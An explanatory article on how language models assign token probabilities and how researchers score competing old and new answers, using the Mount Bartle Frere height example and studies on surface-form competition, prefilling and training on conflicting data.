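# What a language model's token probabilities reveal about the answers it does not give

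## How a language model assigns probabilities to answers

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its replies by picking one of these words or fragments, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. Readers see only the text that was picked, but anyone with access to the probabilities can also check how much probability the model assigned to an answer it didn't give, such as a superseded measurement or the name of a former prime minister.

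Researchers use these probabilities to judge what a model has kept from its training. They usually compare two candidate answers to one question, an old value that the model learned first and a new value that later training or a change in the world has put in its place. When the model outputs the new value, the old value's probability may be close to zero or only slightly lower than the new value's. The reply is the same either way, but the probabilities can distinguish the two cases, though it is harder to say what a small remaining probability for the old value means.

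### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which generally keeps common words whole and splits uncommon ones. Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, gives the example of a vocabulary that has a single token for "undoubtedly" but builds "bestest" from smaller pieces. Numbers are split too. The OpenAI models discussed below read "1,611" as three tokens: "1", the comma, and "611".

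For each token in the vocabulary the model's network produces a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the shares add up to one. If u_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work this through for the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to 7.49, and the probabilities come to 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

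Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a non-zero probability, even nonsensical ones, because an exponential is never zero. A non-zero probability for an outdated answer is therefore informative only when compared with the probabilities of other wrong answers. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on their logits, because the total cancels out: p_a / p_b = exp(u_a − u_b). If a third token's logit rises, both probabilities fall but their ratio stays the same.

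Researchers usually record the natural logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability, because it keeps very small values readable. A probability of 99.3% has a log-probability of −0.007, and one of 0.7% has −4.96. Programmers can request these numbers through OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software calls the company's models, and OpenAI's *Using logprobs* shows how. According to lundgrenio's personal blog post *Playing with Temperature and Top-p in Open AI's API*, the API lists at most 20 alternatives for each token, and the reported values can vary noticeably from one call to the next, so a careful user averages over several calls.

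We can then compare candidate answers by looking up their probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify a sentence as positive or negative by asking the model for its sentiment and checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. Factual questions work the same way, but most answers are several tokens long, so the whole string needs a score. If the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model first has to give "Charles" a high probability and then, with "Charles" added to the text, do the same for "Darwin".

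### From probabilities to a single reply

Choosing one token from the distribution is called decoding. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token, so the output doesn't show the other tokens or their probabilities. The output is the same whether the top token has 51% of the probability or 99%, and a runner-up at 49% never appears, however often a user repeats the prompt.

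Greedy decoding should also give the same text every time, but commercial services can be less consistent. Freethought Blogs' *Aside Lets Bisect an LLM* (2025) says that an OpenAI model's output could depend on when the request was sent, even on the supposedly deterministic setting. This matters more when two answers have nearly equal probabilities than when one answer has a probability of 99%.

Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy decoding makes for generic and repetitive prose, which is why most systems use sampling instead. The program draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, as if rolling a loaded die. Pure sampling has its own trouble, because the many improbable tokens together hold enough of the total to produce odd sentences fairly often. The common remedy is a setting called temperature, written τ. The program divides every logit by τ before it applies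 softmax:

p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

At τ = 1, the probabilities don't change. When τ is below 1, the gaps between logits widen and the most likely token becomes more probable. In the four-word example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. When τ is above 1, the distribution flattens, and at τ = 10 the four words have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

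A temperature of τ raises the ratio between two answers' probabilities to the power 1/τ. An answer that is 142 times less likely than another at τ = 1 is about 20,000 times less likely at τ = 0.5. A chatbot running at a low temperature may therefore never show users an alternative that is plainly visible in the underlying probabilities.

### Weights, training and checkpoints

A model's weights are the numbers in its network that determine the logits it produces for a given text, and training adjusts these weights. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a huge amount of text, most of it from the web. At each position they compute a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and they shift the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so a page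 that gives a wrong height trains the model in the same way as a page that gives the right one.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Developers usually then train it on questions and commands paired with suitable responses (instruction tuning), and after that on pairs of responses in which people have marked one as better. A model with such further training, whether to follow instructions or to reason, is called a post-trained model. The familiar chatbots are all post-trained models. They still produce a distribution over next tokens, but it now reflects what makes a good reply as well as what tends to follow in ordinary text.

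Fine-tuning means continuing to train a trained model on new data. For instance, a researcher might fine-tune a model on documents that state a corrected fact, then check whether the model has learned the correction. Unlike fine-tuning, prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged and changes only the text that the model continues.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints at intervals, partly so that they can resume training after a crash. Researchers can put the same question to each checkpoint and plot how the probability of each candidate answer changes over training. Someone who can reach a commercial model only through an API can usually query only the finished model.

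### The height of Mount Bartle Frere

Mount Bartle Frere is the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia, and published sources disagree about its height. Hiking the World's *Hiking Mount Bartle Frere* (2022) reports that a survey in July 2016 revised the official figure from 1,622 metres to 1,611.2, and that many websites kept the old number. Tropical Tourism North Queensland's visitor page, *Mt. Bartle Frere*, still gave 1,622 metres in July 2026.

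The current figure for the south peak, 1,611 metres, was in circulation before the survey that made it official. *Highest Mountains*, a table by the national mapping agency, Geoscience Australia, is dated June 2014 and already lists that height, based on a 1993 database. A model's training data could therefore include both the old and new figures in text written before 2016.

The blog post *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, from about January 2025, used the mountain to examine how language models handle such a conflict. It gave several models the same unfinished sentence: "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is". GPT-2, an early and small model, continued with "about 1,000 metres", which is grammatical but wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a later OpenAI model, wrote 1,611. The two published heights, 1,611 and 1,622, both begin with "1" and a comma,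 so they first differ at the third token. There the model gave "611" a probability of 75.29%, "622" a probability of 23.68%, and the next candidate, "613", only 0.13%.

GPT-4o, which was newer still, put 99.3% on "611" and 0.7% on "622". The blogger then compared these probabilities with what the model writes by sending GPT-4o the question 500 times at temperature 1. It answered 1,611 in 494 cases and 1,622 in the other 6. At 0.7%, the expected count is 3 or 4, and chance alone produces 6 or more about one time in seven, so the result is consistent with the reported probability. Repeated asking is also a poor way to find a rare answer. Someone who asked 100 times would have a roughly even chance of never seeing the old height, but it is visible in the distribution after one look.

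Next the blogger put the irrelevant sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account" in front of the question. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o now gave the mountain's height as 1,622 metres and noted the coincidence with the bank balance. Through the API, the probability of "622" rose from 0.7% to 67.9%.

| Model and prompt | "611" | "622" | Ratio of "611" to "622" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, height question only | 75.29% | 23.68% | 3.2 |
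| GPT-4o, height question only | 99.3% | 0.7% | 142 |
| GPT-4o, bank balance first | 32.1% | 67.9% | 0.47 |

The sentence about money shifted the ratio by a factor of about 300 without changing the model's weights. According to the blogger, GPT-4o had learned both heights, so a slight change of context was enough to shift probability from one to the other. The blogger argues that a balance of 100,000 dollars would not have made the model call the mountain 100,000 metres high.

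This is plausible, but some of the jump may be plain copying, since language models tend to repeat strings that have just appeared in their context. The blogger predicted the result of the 100,000-dollar case but reported no run of it, and an absurd height is too easy a comparison. A better control would have been a believable number that nobody has published for this mountain, such as 1,634. If that had moved the answer nearly as far, we could explain the jump without assuming that the old height has a special status in the model.

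Other systems behaved differently. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ignored the bank balance and identified 1,622 as an older figure that had since been corrected. But when the blogger asked it for a table of the Australian states with their areas and highest elevations, it entered 1,622 for Queensland without comment. OpenAI's o1, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, gave 1,622 as the commonly listed and officially recognised height and mentioned 1,611 as a variant. Both models could produce either number, and which one came first depended on the form of the request.

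These results come from one person's informal test of a single fact, on models that newer ones have since replaced. The percentages don't indicate how a current system would answer, but they illustrate the whole mechanism with a small example and raise two questions that a larger experiment would also have to address.

GPT-4o's training evidently gave "622" an advantage over neighbouring numbers. Its 0.7% probability is almost certainly more than the small amount softmax gives every token. All the remaining tokens at that position had a combined probability of about 0.001%, roughly 1/700 of that for "622". The 0.7% could reflect a stored second answer, or only how often the two numbers appear in web text. It also depends on the context, since one added sentence raised it to 67.9%.

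The other question is whether the 0.7% probability of 1,622 would shrink with further training. Another page that gives the height as 1,611 would change the model little, because the loss on a token that already has 99.3% is only 0.007. A page that gives 1,622 would incur a loss of 4.96 and push the model much harder the other way. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and GPT-4o were trained separately, so the fall from 23.68% in the first to 0.7% in the second cannot show how the probability changed during either model's training. Measuring that requires successive checkpoints of the same model.

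## How to score two competing answers

The two published heights of Mount Bartle Frere differ at one token, so the blogger could read both probabilities from a single distribution. Most old and new values differ at several tokens, and many differ in length, so a researcher needs a score for each whole answer. The researcher fixes a prompt, lists the candidate answers, scores each one with the model and compares the scores. Small choices in this procedure can change which answer scores higher.

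### Scoring a whole answer

The researcher can choose any candidate answers to compare, including ones the model would not write. The prompt should be the same for every candidate and stop where the answer would begin, as in "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is".

Scoring relies on teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a fixed answer token by token and recording the probability it gives each token. This works even if the model might have written a different answer. *JET* (2026) describes a method for deciding among candidate answers. The method scores them this way and keeps the full vocabulary in the softmax denominator. Including only the candidates in the denominator would hide how much probability the model gives to other text.

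Write x for the prompt and y for an answer of m tokens, y_1 to y_m. The answer's log-probability is the sum over its tokens:

log P(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

The per-token mean divides this sum by m. The margin compares the two answers and is positive when the model favours the new one:

margin = log P(new | x) − log P(old | x)

Some researchers report a share renormalised over the candidates instead. For the old value it is

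share(old) = P(old | x) / (P(old | x) + P(new | x))

To see how far these scores can differ, suppose the old value has two tokens, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.98, and the new value has three, with probabilities 0.20, 0.99 and 0.97.

| Score | Old value | New value | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 29.4% | 19.2% | Old |
| Summed log-probability | −1.22 | −1.65 | Old |
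| Per-token mean | −0.61 | −0.55 | New |
| Renormalised share | 60% | 40% | Old |

The margin is −0.43, which makes the old value about 1.5 times as probable as the new one. Each sum is the expected share of sampled replies that begin with that value at temperature 1, so about 294 of every 1,000 replies would begin with the old value and 192 with the new.

The per-token mean reverses the order because only the first token of each answer is doubtful, and the new value averages that token's low log-probability over three tokens instead of two. If the old value ended with one more token at 0.99, such as a unit of measurement, its mean would rise to −0.41 and it would rank first again, although the longer string is slightly less probable than the shorter one.

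Researchers use the mean log probability per token because every extra token lowers the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Whether the mean improves accuracy depends on the task. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) compared the two scores on multiple-choice tests. With the largest GPT-3 model, using the mean instead of the sum raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions. The sum is the safer choice for comparing two short factual answers, and a result that holds under only one of the two scores is weak.

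The renormalised share has a different fault in that it ignores the probability of all other answers. The old value's 60% share is only about 29% of the model's total probability, because 51% goes to neither candidate. If a third answer holds most of that 51%, the model will usually write the third answer. A share is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the candidates' total probability.

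All these formulas assume temperature 1. Ansari (2026) had to allow for other temperatures in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, which computed the probability of every integer in a range for a model prompted to pick one at random. A temperature of τ raises the ratio of two tokens' probabilities at the same position to the power 1/τ, but we can't score a longer answer by dividing its summed log-probability by τ. We have to recompute the softmax at each step, because temperature acts on the logits at every position.

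### Several wordings for one answer

A log-probability belongs to one exact string, but most answers can be worded in several ways, such as "NYC" and "New York City". Because the total probability is fixed, a higher probability for one wording, or surface form, leaves less for the others. Holtzman and colleagues named this problem surface-form competition. Their main example asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option on the list is "whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, so a worse option such as "puddle" can score higher.

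In another of their examples, GPT-3 had to complete a sentence about why a bar closed. "It was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" one of about −20, so the second reason was about 55 times less probable, though equally good. The same distortion can affect outdated facts. If most web pages write the old value in one standard way but use several names for the new one, comparing the probabilities of one string for each value will favour the old value.

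The obvious remedy is to list the ways each value can be written and add up their probabilities (not their log-probabilities). The list is short for a height ("1,611", "1611" and perhaps a version with a space), but it may never be complete for a person or an organisation.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a test of whether unlisted wordings could change which answer wins. They cannot if the probability left over after adding up the listed candidates is smaller than the gap between the top two. In the paper's illustration, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.20, so "whirlpool bath" would win even if all of the remainder belonged to synonyms of "puddle". The invented example above fails this test, with 0.51 left over and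 a gap of 0.10, so other wordings of the new value could easily put it ahead.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no list of synonyms. It compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a generic lead-in, d:

score(y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | d)

For the mountain, d could be "The height of the mountain, in metres, is". The score would measure how much the name Bartle Frere raises the probability of each figure, and it would discount a number that is just common in text. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method came first or joint first on 62.5% of the test sets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7%.

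Those models are now outdated, and the correction's advantage was already shrinking two years later. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it generally lowered accuracy for the strongest models they tested, text-davinci-003 and FLAN-T5, both post-trained. It still helped when the prompt didn't show the options, as is usual when comparing old and new values. But the corrected score is no longer a probability, so it doesn't measure how often the model would give either answer.

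### Where an answer starts and stops

The scores so far count every reply that begins with the candidate, including replies that go on to become something else. The string "1,611" also begins "1,611.2", the more exact figure from the 2016 survey. That overlap is harmless, but Ansari had to keep "1" apart from "17", and did so by multiplying each answer's probability by the probability that the answer stops there:

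P(answer) = P(tokens of the answer | x) × P(stop | x, answer)

Ansari treated line breaks and the tokens that end a text or a chat turn as stops. This suits a prompt that asks only for a number. In running text, a height is often followed by "metres above sea level", so such a strict rule would discard good answers.

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive a version for running text. The tokenisers of many models, including the GPT family, mark where a word begins, usually by attaching the preceding space to its first token, but do not mark where it ends. After "She saw the", the token for "mark" is therefore also the start of "marker". The corrected formula is

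p(word) = p(tokens of the word) × B(after the word) / B(before the word)

where B is the total probability of all tokens that begin a new word or end the text. When two candidates follow the same prompt, B(before the word) is the same for both and cancels out of the margin. Only the other factor can change the comparison.

*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) illustrates the error with "I was a mat". The next token is very likely to be "ron", so the uncorrected score for "mat" includes probability that belongs to "matron". The effect can be modest. When Pimentel and Meister recomputed two earlier linguistic analyses with the right formula, the measured quantities changed but the conclusions held. The error should matter more when one candidate often begins a longer name or number.

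The space before an answer causes a related problem. In most tokenisers, "17" with a leading space and "17" without one are different tokens, and Ansari notes that their probabilities can differ greatly. The model favours one or the other depending on whether the prompt stops mid-sentence or at the end of a chat turn. A researcher who scores only one of them gets a wrong number that looks plausible, with no error message. Ansari recommends scoring both and adding their probabilities.

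The same choice affects tests that read the probability of an option letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared tokenising the space together with the letter and tokenising the two separately. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this difference alone changed accuracy by up to 11% and altered the ranking of models.

Some answers start with the same tokens, as the two heights of Mount Bartle Frere do, so a score based on the first token would be the same for both. Scoring the whole string avoids this, because the shared tokens add the same amount to both sums and cancel in the margin. For GPT-4o, the margin between 1,611 and 1,622 is −0.007 − (−4.96), or about 4.95, all of it from the third token.

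A comparison that starts at the third token assumes that the model has already written "1,". If the model would rarely begin that way, the margin applies to few of its answers. The probability of the shared opening is therefore worth reporting too.

Guo and colleagues warn that an answer can split into different tokens on its own than it does after the prompt. To find the part the two answers share, the researcher should therefore tokenise each candidate as a continuation of the actual prompt.

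### When the reply opens with something else

A base model usually continues an unfinished sentence with the missing word, but a post-trained model may begin with "Sure", restate the question or decline to answer. In those cases, its probabilities at the first position are weak evidence of the answer it will reach.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of reading the answers of six post-trained models to multiple-choice questions. One takes the option letter with the highest first-token probability, and the other takes the option given in the written reply. On opinion-survey questions, the two answers differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, they differed in 51.4% of cases for the same model, and its accuracy was 41.0% by written answer but 34.9% by first token. For the largest Llama 2 model, they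 differed in 13.2% of cases on MMLU.

A sample answer in the prompt made the first-token method less reliable. When Wang and colleagues included the line "Answer: C" to show the format, the method picked C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more robust to changes in the questions.

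These percentages describe models from 2023 and 2024 and shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the fault persists. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that a post-trained Gemma 4 model gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems, while the twentieth most likely had about 0.0000003. When the researchers forced the model to start with a less likely token, it still solved the problems almost as often. The high probability reflected how the model tends to start a reply and had little to do with whether the answer would be right.

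Guo and colleagues found a case in which a score looked normal but came from the wrong position. They quoted a reading-comprehension question in the prompt, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked how many of 100 readers, given only a short note about the passage, would answer correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the possible replies. On 118 of 120 items, Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), gave the highest first-token probability to a letter, because it answered the quoted question first.

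The five numbers had a median total probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, but renormalising over them still produced a plausible-looking forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecast had a 0.49 probability of ranking a passage the reader got right above one the reader got wrong, which is no better than chance.

The remedy in this and earlier work is to write the start of the reply for the model. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) recommends this because the first token may be outside the set of options, or may only look like an option, as in "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. Guo and colleagues started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". On all nine models they scored this way, the options' median probability rose from below one half to above it. The ranking score for the three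 Qwen3 models rose from 0.49 to 0.62, though their forecasts were still poor.

Models that write out their reasoning need a further adjustment. Ansari found that Qwen3-0.6B put 99.965% of the probability on the token that opens its reasoning and only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ on all the valid integers combined. Ansari switched the reasoning off, so the results may not describe the model in its default mode.

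Prefilling doesn't remove every stray continuation. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues) measured how much probability ten open-weight models, chosen to reflect the state of the art in late 2025, gave to tokens outside the expected answers. That probability averaged 2% or less for dice rolls. For medical diagnoses it reached 24.9% with one Mistral model, which began with asterisks to put the diagnosis in bold type. Other discarded continuations included "five" in place of "5".

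Some of the probability outside the candidate list may belong to the candidates in another form. Printing the most probable tokens outside the list shows which ones are surface forms of an answer, so that their probability can be added to that answer's and the remainder reported. Guo and colleagues treat a median total below one half for the candidates as a warning sign. Even a high total doesn't guarantee a good score, because the probability may be on the wrong candidate.

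### Multiple choice, truth judgements and lists

A researcher could avoid many of these problems by asking the model to choose between labelled options, as in "Is the height A) 1,611 or B) 1,622 metres?" The only candidates to score are then "A" and "B", which are each one token long and have no synonyms. But the prompt now contains both values, so the model only has to recognise the old one rather than recall it, and the order of the options can influence the result.

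Wiegreffe and colleagues found that giving models the answer options from MMLU without the question raised the total probability of those options from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the total by only about 3 percentage points but raised accuracy by about 12. An old value may therefore have a high probability in a multiple-choice prompt simply because it is one of the listed options.

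Direct completion and multiple choice can also give opposite results. Mondal and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B figures on mental health among hospital staff, which implied that a worker named Sam had about an 11% chance of anxiety and a 15% chance of burnout. When asked for the probability of anxiety in multiple-choice form, the model put 99.96% on the right option. When completing a sentence naming the condition Sam was most likely to have, it put 99.08% on anxiety, the wrong choice. The two tasks differ slightly, since the second requires comparing conditions, but similar gaps appeared across the ten models and several other scenarios.

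Direct completion is not necessarily more trustworthy than multiple choice. In the same experiments, mentioning an earlier, unrelated die roll distorted the probabilities for the next roll. Direct completion shows what the model is likely to write in a given context, while multiple choice shows what it selects from a list.

Another option is to present one candidate at a time, ask the model whether it is true, and read the probability of "True". Researchers call this score P(True) and usually trace it to work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. One advantage for comparing old and new values is that each value is scored separately, so both scores can be high or both low. The drawback is that the prompt has to state the value, and in the bank-balance test, just mentioning 1,622 raised its probability.

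P(True) also depends on reading the right token. Guo and colleagues tested the default version in lm-polygraph, a software library for measuring models' uncertainty. The prompt labels the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False", but the program reads the probability of the word "True". On 500 MMLU questions and 500 trivia questions, the three Qwen3 models were instead about to write an option letter or the label. "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million.

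| How Guo and colleagues read the score | MMLU | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "True", as in the library | No better than chance | Worse than chance |
| "True" renormalised against "False" | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| Labels "(A)" and "(B)", after a prefilled opening | 0.632 | 0.868 |

The figures give the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Renormalising "True" against "False" made the score usable even though the two words had almost no probability, but the same step did not improve the forecasts about 100 readers. A score is therefore suspect when the two answers have a tiny total probability, but only a test against known answers can show whether it still works.

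The simplest approach is to ask the model to list every possible answer. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) compares such lists with the model's probabilities, using number sequences that have more than one correct continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 can lead to 15 or to 19, depending on the rule. When text-davinci-003 gave one correct continuation, it almost always assigned the other a higher probability than any wrong number. The median log-probability was −13.8 for correct numbers it didn't give and −20.7 for wrong ones, which makes the correct numbers about 1,000 times as probable.

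When Bartsch and colleagues asked models to list all the correct continuations, the best result covered only 41% of them. The models rarely listed wrong numbers, so only the presence of an answer on a list was informative. The study used old models and arithmetic puzzles, and a current model might well produce fuller lists. Its control is useful for outdated facts because an old value stands out only if it scores higher than comparable wrong answers.

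Hu and Levy made the general argument earlier in 2023. Mondal and colleagues summarise them as saying that a model's replies to questions show its performance, while the probabilities it gives to strings show its competence, and that the two can differ. Wang and colleagues cite the same work as advice to measure probabilities directly instead of prompting when direct measurement is easy. It is easy when comparing two known values, provided that the researcher can get the probabilities.

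### Sampling when the probabilities are unavailable

When log-probabilities are unavailable, you can estimate an answer's probability by asking the model the same question n times. If the answer appears k times, the estimate is k/n, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability.

If an old value has a true probability of 1%, we expect it to appear 5 times in 500 samples. The standard error of the estimated probability is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 500), or 0.44 percentage points. In about 98% of such experiments, the value would appear between 1 and 10 times, giving estimates from 0.2% to 2%. In roughly one in 150, it would not appear at all. We would need about 9,900 samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true probability. If an answer never appears in 500 samples, we can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 0.6%.

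These figures assume that the service samples from the full distribution, but many programs first discard the least likely tokens. Under a common setting called top-p, the program keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 95%. GPT-4o gave "611" a probability of 99.3%, so a 95% cutoff would remove "622", and repeating the question would never produce it.

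Sampling does have advantages. It counts finished replies, so it works whether the model opens with "Sure" or with a page of reasoning. The person counting can also group different wordings of the same answer. Sampling is also a good check on a computed score. Ansari calculated that Qwen3-0.6B, when asked for a number from 1 to 30, would give 15 in 57.9% of its valid answers. In 5,000 samples, the figure was 58.7%.

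A computed score has no sampling error, but it isn't perfectly reproducible. When Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different hardware and number formats, the favourite integer matched in 96.2% of 3,715 comparisons. Such differences between machines could also change the sign of a margin close to zero.

Researchers can run open-weight models themselves and read every logit. Guo, Ansari and Mondal and their colleagues all used such models. Commercial services have given less dependable access to token probabilities. In 2023 Bartsch and colleagues could get log-probabilities for only one of the OpenAI models in their main comparison, with at most five alternatives per token, and OpenAI was already retiring that interface. In September 2025 *MORABLES*, a test of moral reasoning about fables, reported that OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens for GPT-4o,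 but that Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 lacked the feature.

Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the 2025 list doesn't show which services return log-probabilities in late 2026. Researchers should check each model's current documentation, including what kind of access it describes. A list of 20 alternatives is enough for option letters, which *MORABLES* consistently found there, but an old value may rank lower. In that case, we know only that its probability is no higher than the twentieth token's.

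Longer answers are even harder to score. If the service reports alternatives only for the reply it has just written, it gives no probabilities for the later tokens of an answer the model didn't choose. Full teacher forcing requires a service that scores text the user supplies.

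## Why an outdated and a current answer can coexist in one model

A model can assign probability to two incompatible answers because its training text contains both. The training loss doesn't depend on whether a page is true or how old it is, so when pages disagree, the model gets the lowest loss by dividing its probability between the answers in proportion to how often each occurs.

### Training on pages that disagree

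Suppose 100 web pages contain the same sentence about a mountain's height. On 75 of them it ends with the old value and on 25 with the new one, and each value is a single token. If the model gives the old value a probability of p and the new value the rest, its average loss over the 100 pages is

L(p) = −0.75 ln p − 0.25 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.75/p + 0.25/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.75, where the loss is 0.562. An even split would raise the loss to 0.693. A 99% probability for the old value would raise it to 1.159, because each of the 25 pages with the new value would then incur a loss of 4.6.

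The same balance appears in the logits. Each page with the old value raises that value's logit in proportion to 1 − p, and each page with the new value lowers it in proportion to p. At p = 0.75, the increases total 75 × 0.25 = 18.75 and the decreases total 25 × 0.75 = 18.75, so they cancel. The rarer answer keeps its share because each of its pages changes the logit three times as much.

The result holds for any number of answers. If answer i appears on a share q_i of the pages and the model gives it a probability of p_i, the average loss is

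L = −Σ q_i ln p_i = −Σ q_i ln q_i + Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the pages, which the model can't change. The second is never negative and is zero only when every p_i equals q_i. A model that reaches this minimum matches the frequencies in its training text.

In the 75/25 example, the margin would be ln(0.25/0.75), or −1.10. Greedy decoding would produce the old value every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would produce the new one in a quarter of replies. This split lasts only while the training data includes both kinds of page.

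### Dates, wording and limited capacity

The derivation assumes that all the pages have the same text before the answer. In practice they differ, and the rule then applies to each context separately. Suppose 40 of the 100 pages begin with "In 2010" and give the old value, 20 begin with "In 2020" and give the new one, and the other 40 have no date, with 35 giving the old value and 5 the new. The lowest loss now requires these probabilities:

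| Start of the prompt | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| "In 2010" | 100% | 0% |
| "In 2020" | 0% | 100% |
| No date | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The new value is on 25% of the pages, but its probability is 12.5% without a date and 100% with the right date. We therefore can't infer the share of web pages that give an answer from the probability a model assigns to it. GPT-4o's probability of 0.7% for the old height of Mount Bartle Frere doesn't mean that 0.7% of pages gave that height.

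Most training text doesn't come with a date. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, called the result "averaging". If LeBron James plays basketball for the Cavaliers in some articles and for the Lakers in others, the model may have low confidence in both answers. The researchers trained two versions of T5, a model that fills in blanks, on the same news text from 2010 to 2018, and gave only one version the year of each text.

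On questions about changing facts from those years, the dated version scored 29.6 out of 100 and the undated one 28.1. The score measures word overlap with the right answer. The undated version often named whichever person or team had been more prominent in the period, as frequency matching would predict. But the gain from dates was small, and the score covers only the answers the models wrote, so it doesn't show how the undated version divided its probability.

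*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports that factual recall is also highly sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt. It cites a finding that training on "A robin is a bird" did not make "Robins can fly" more probable. Likewise, training on a page that announces a new chief executive might leave the old name more probable than the new one in prompts that phrase the question differently.

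The derivation also assumes that the model can fit every frequency exactly. A real model has a limited number of weights, and many facts appear only a few times in its training text. According to the survey, accuracy on a question rises with the number of related documents in the training text and falls when those documents are removed. For a rarely mentioned fact, the model may assign much of its probability to answers that no page contained.

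### Correct and corrupted solutions at equal frequency

Frequency matching also fails when one answer follows a pattern that the model can learn and the other doesn't. Krestnikov (2026) measured this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one set of texts, while in another, a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

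A simple comparison between the correct solution and the one error in the training text would be misleading. A model that can't remember which random error went with a problem may spread half its probability over a dozen possible errors. The correct solution would then have 50% and each error about 4%, so the correct one would win even though the model gave the two sides equal weight. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that the program could have generated:

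share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ_i P(false_i))

Pair accuracy is the share of problems on which the correct solution has a better per-token mean than the single error in the training text. A model that only matched frequencies would score 0.500. The results below are averages over four training runs.

| Model size (weights) | Random errors: correct share | Random errors: pair accuracy | False rule: correct share, equal lengths |
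|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

Only the largest of these models favoured correct solutions over random errors, by 9 percentage points. When measured by pair accuracy, its advantage was 37 points, and models of every size showed a preference for correct solutions. On a second set of texts, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, the correct share was 59.4% for the largest model and above 50% for all models with at least 12 million weights.

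The low shares for the smallest models don't mean that they were biased toward errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems with no errors, the 86-million-weight model assigned 99.7% of the probability to correct solutions, but the 3.5-million-weight model assigned them only 64.1%. The rest went to wrong solutions that weren't in its training data.

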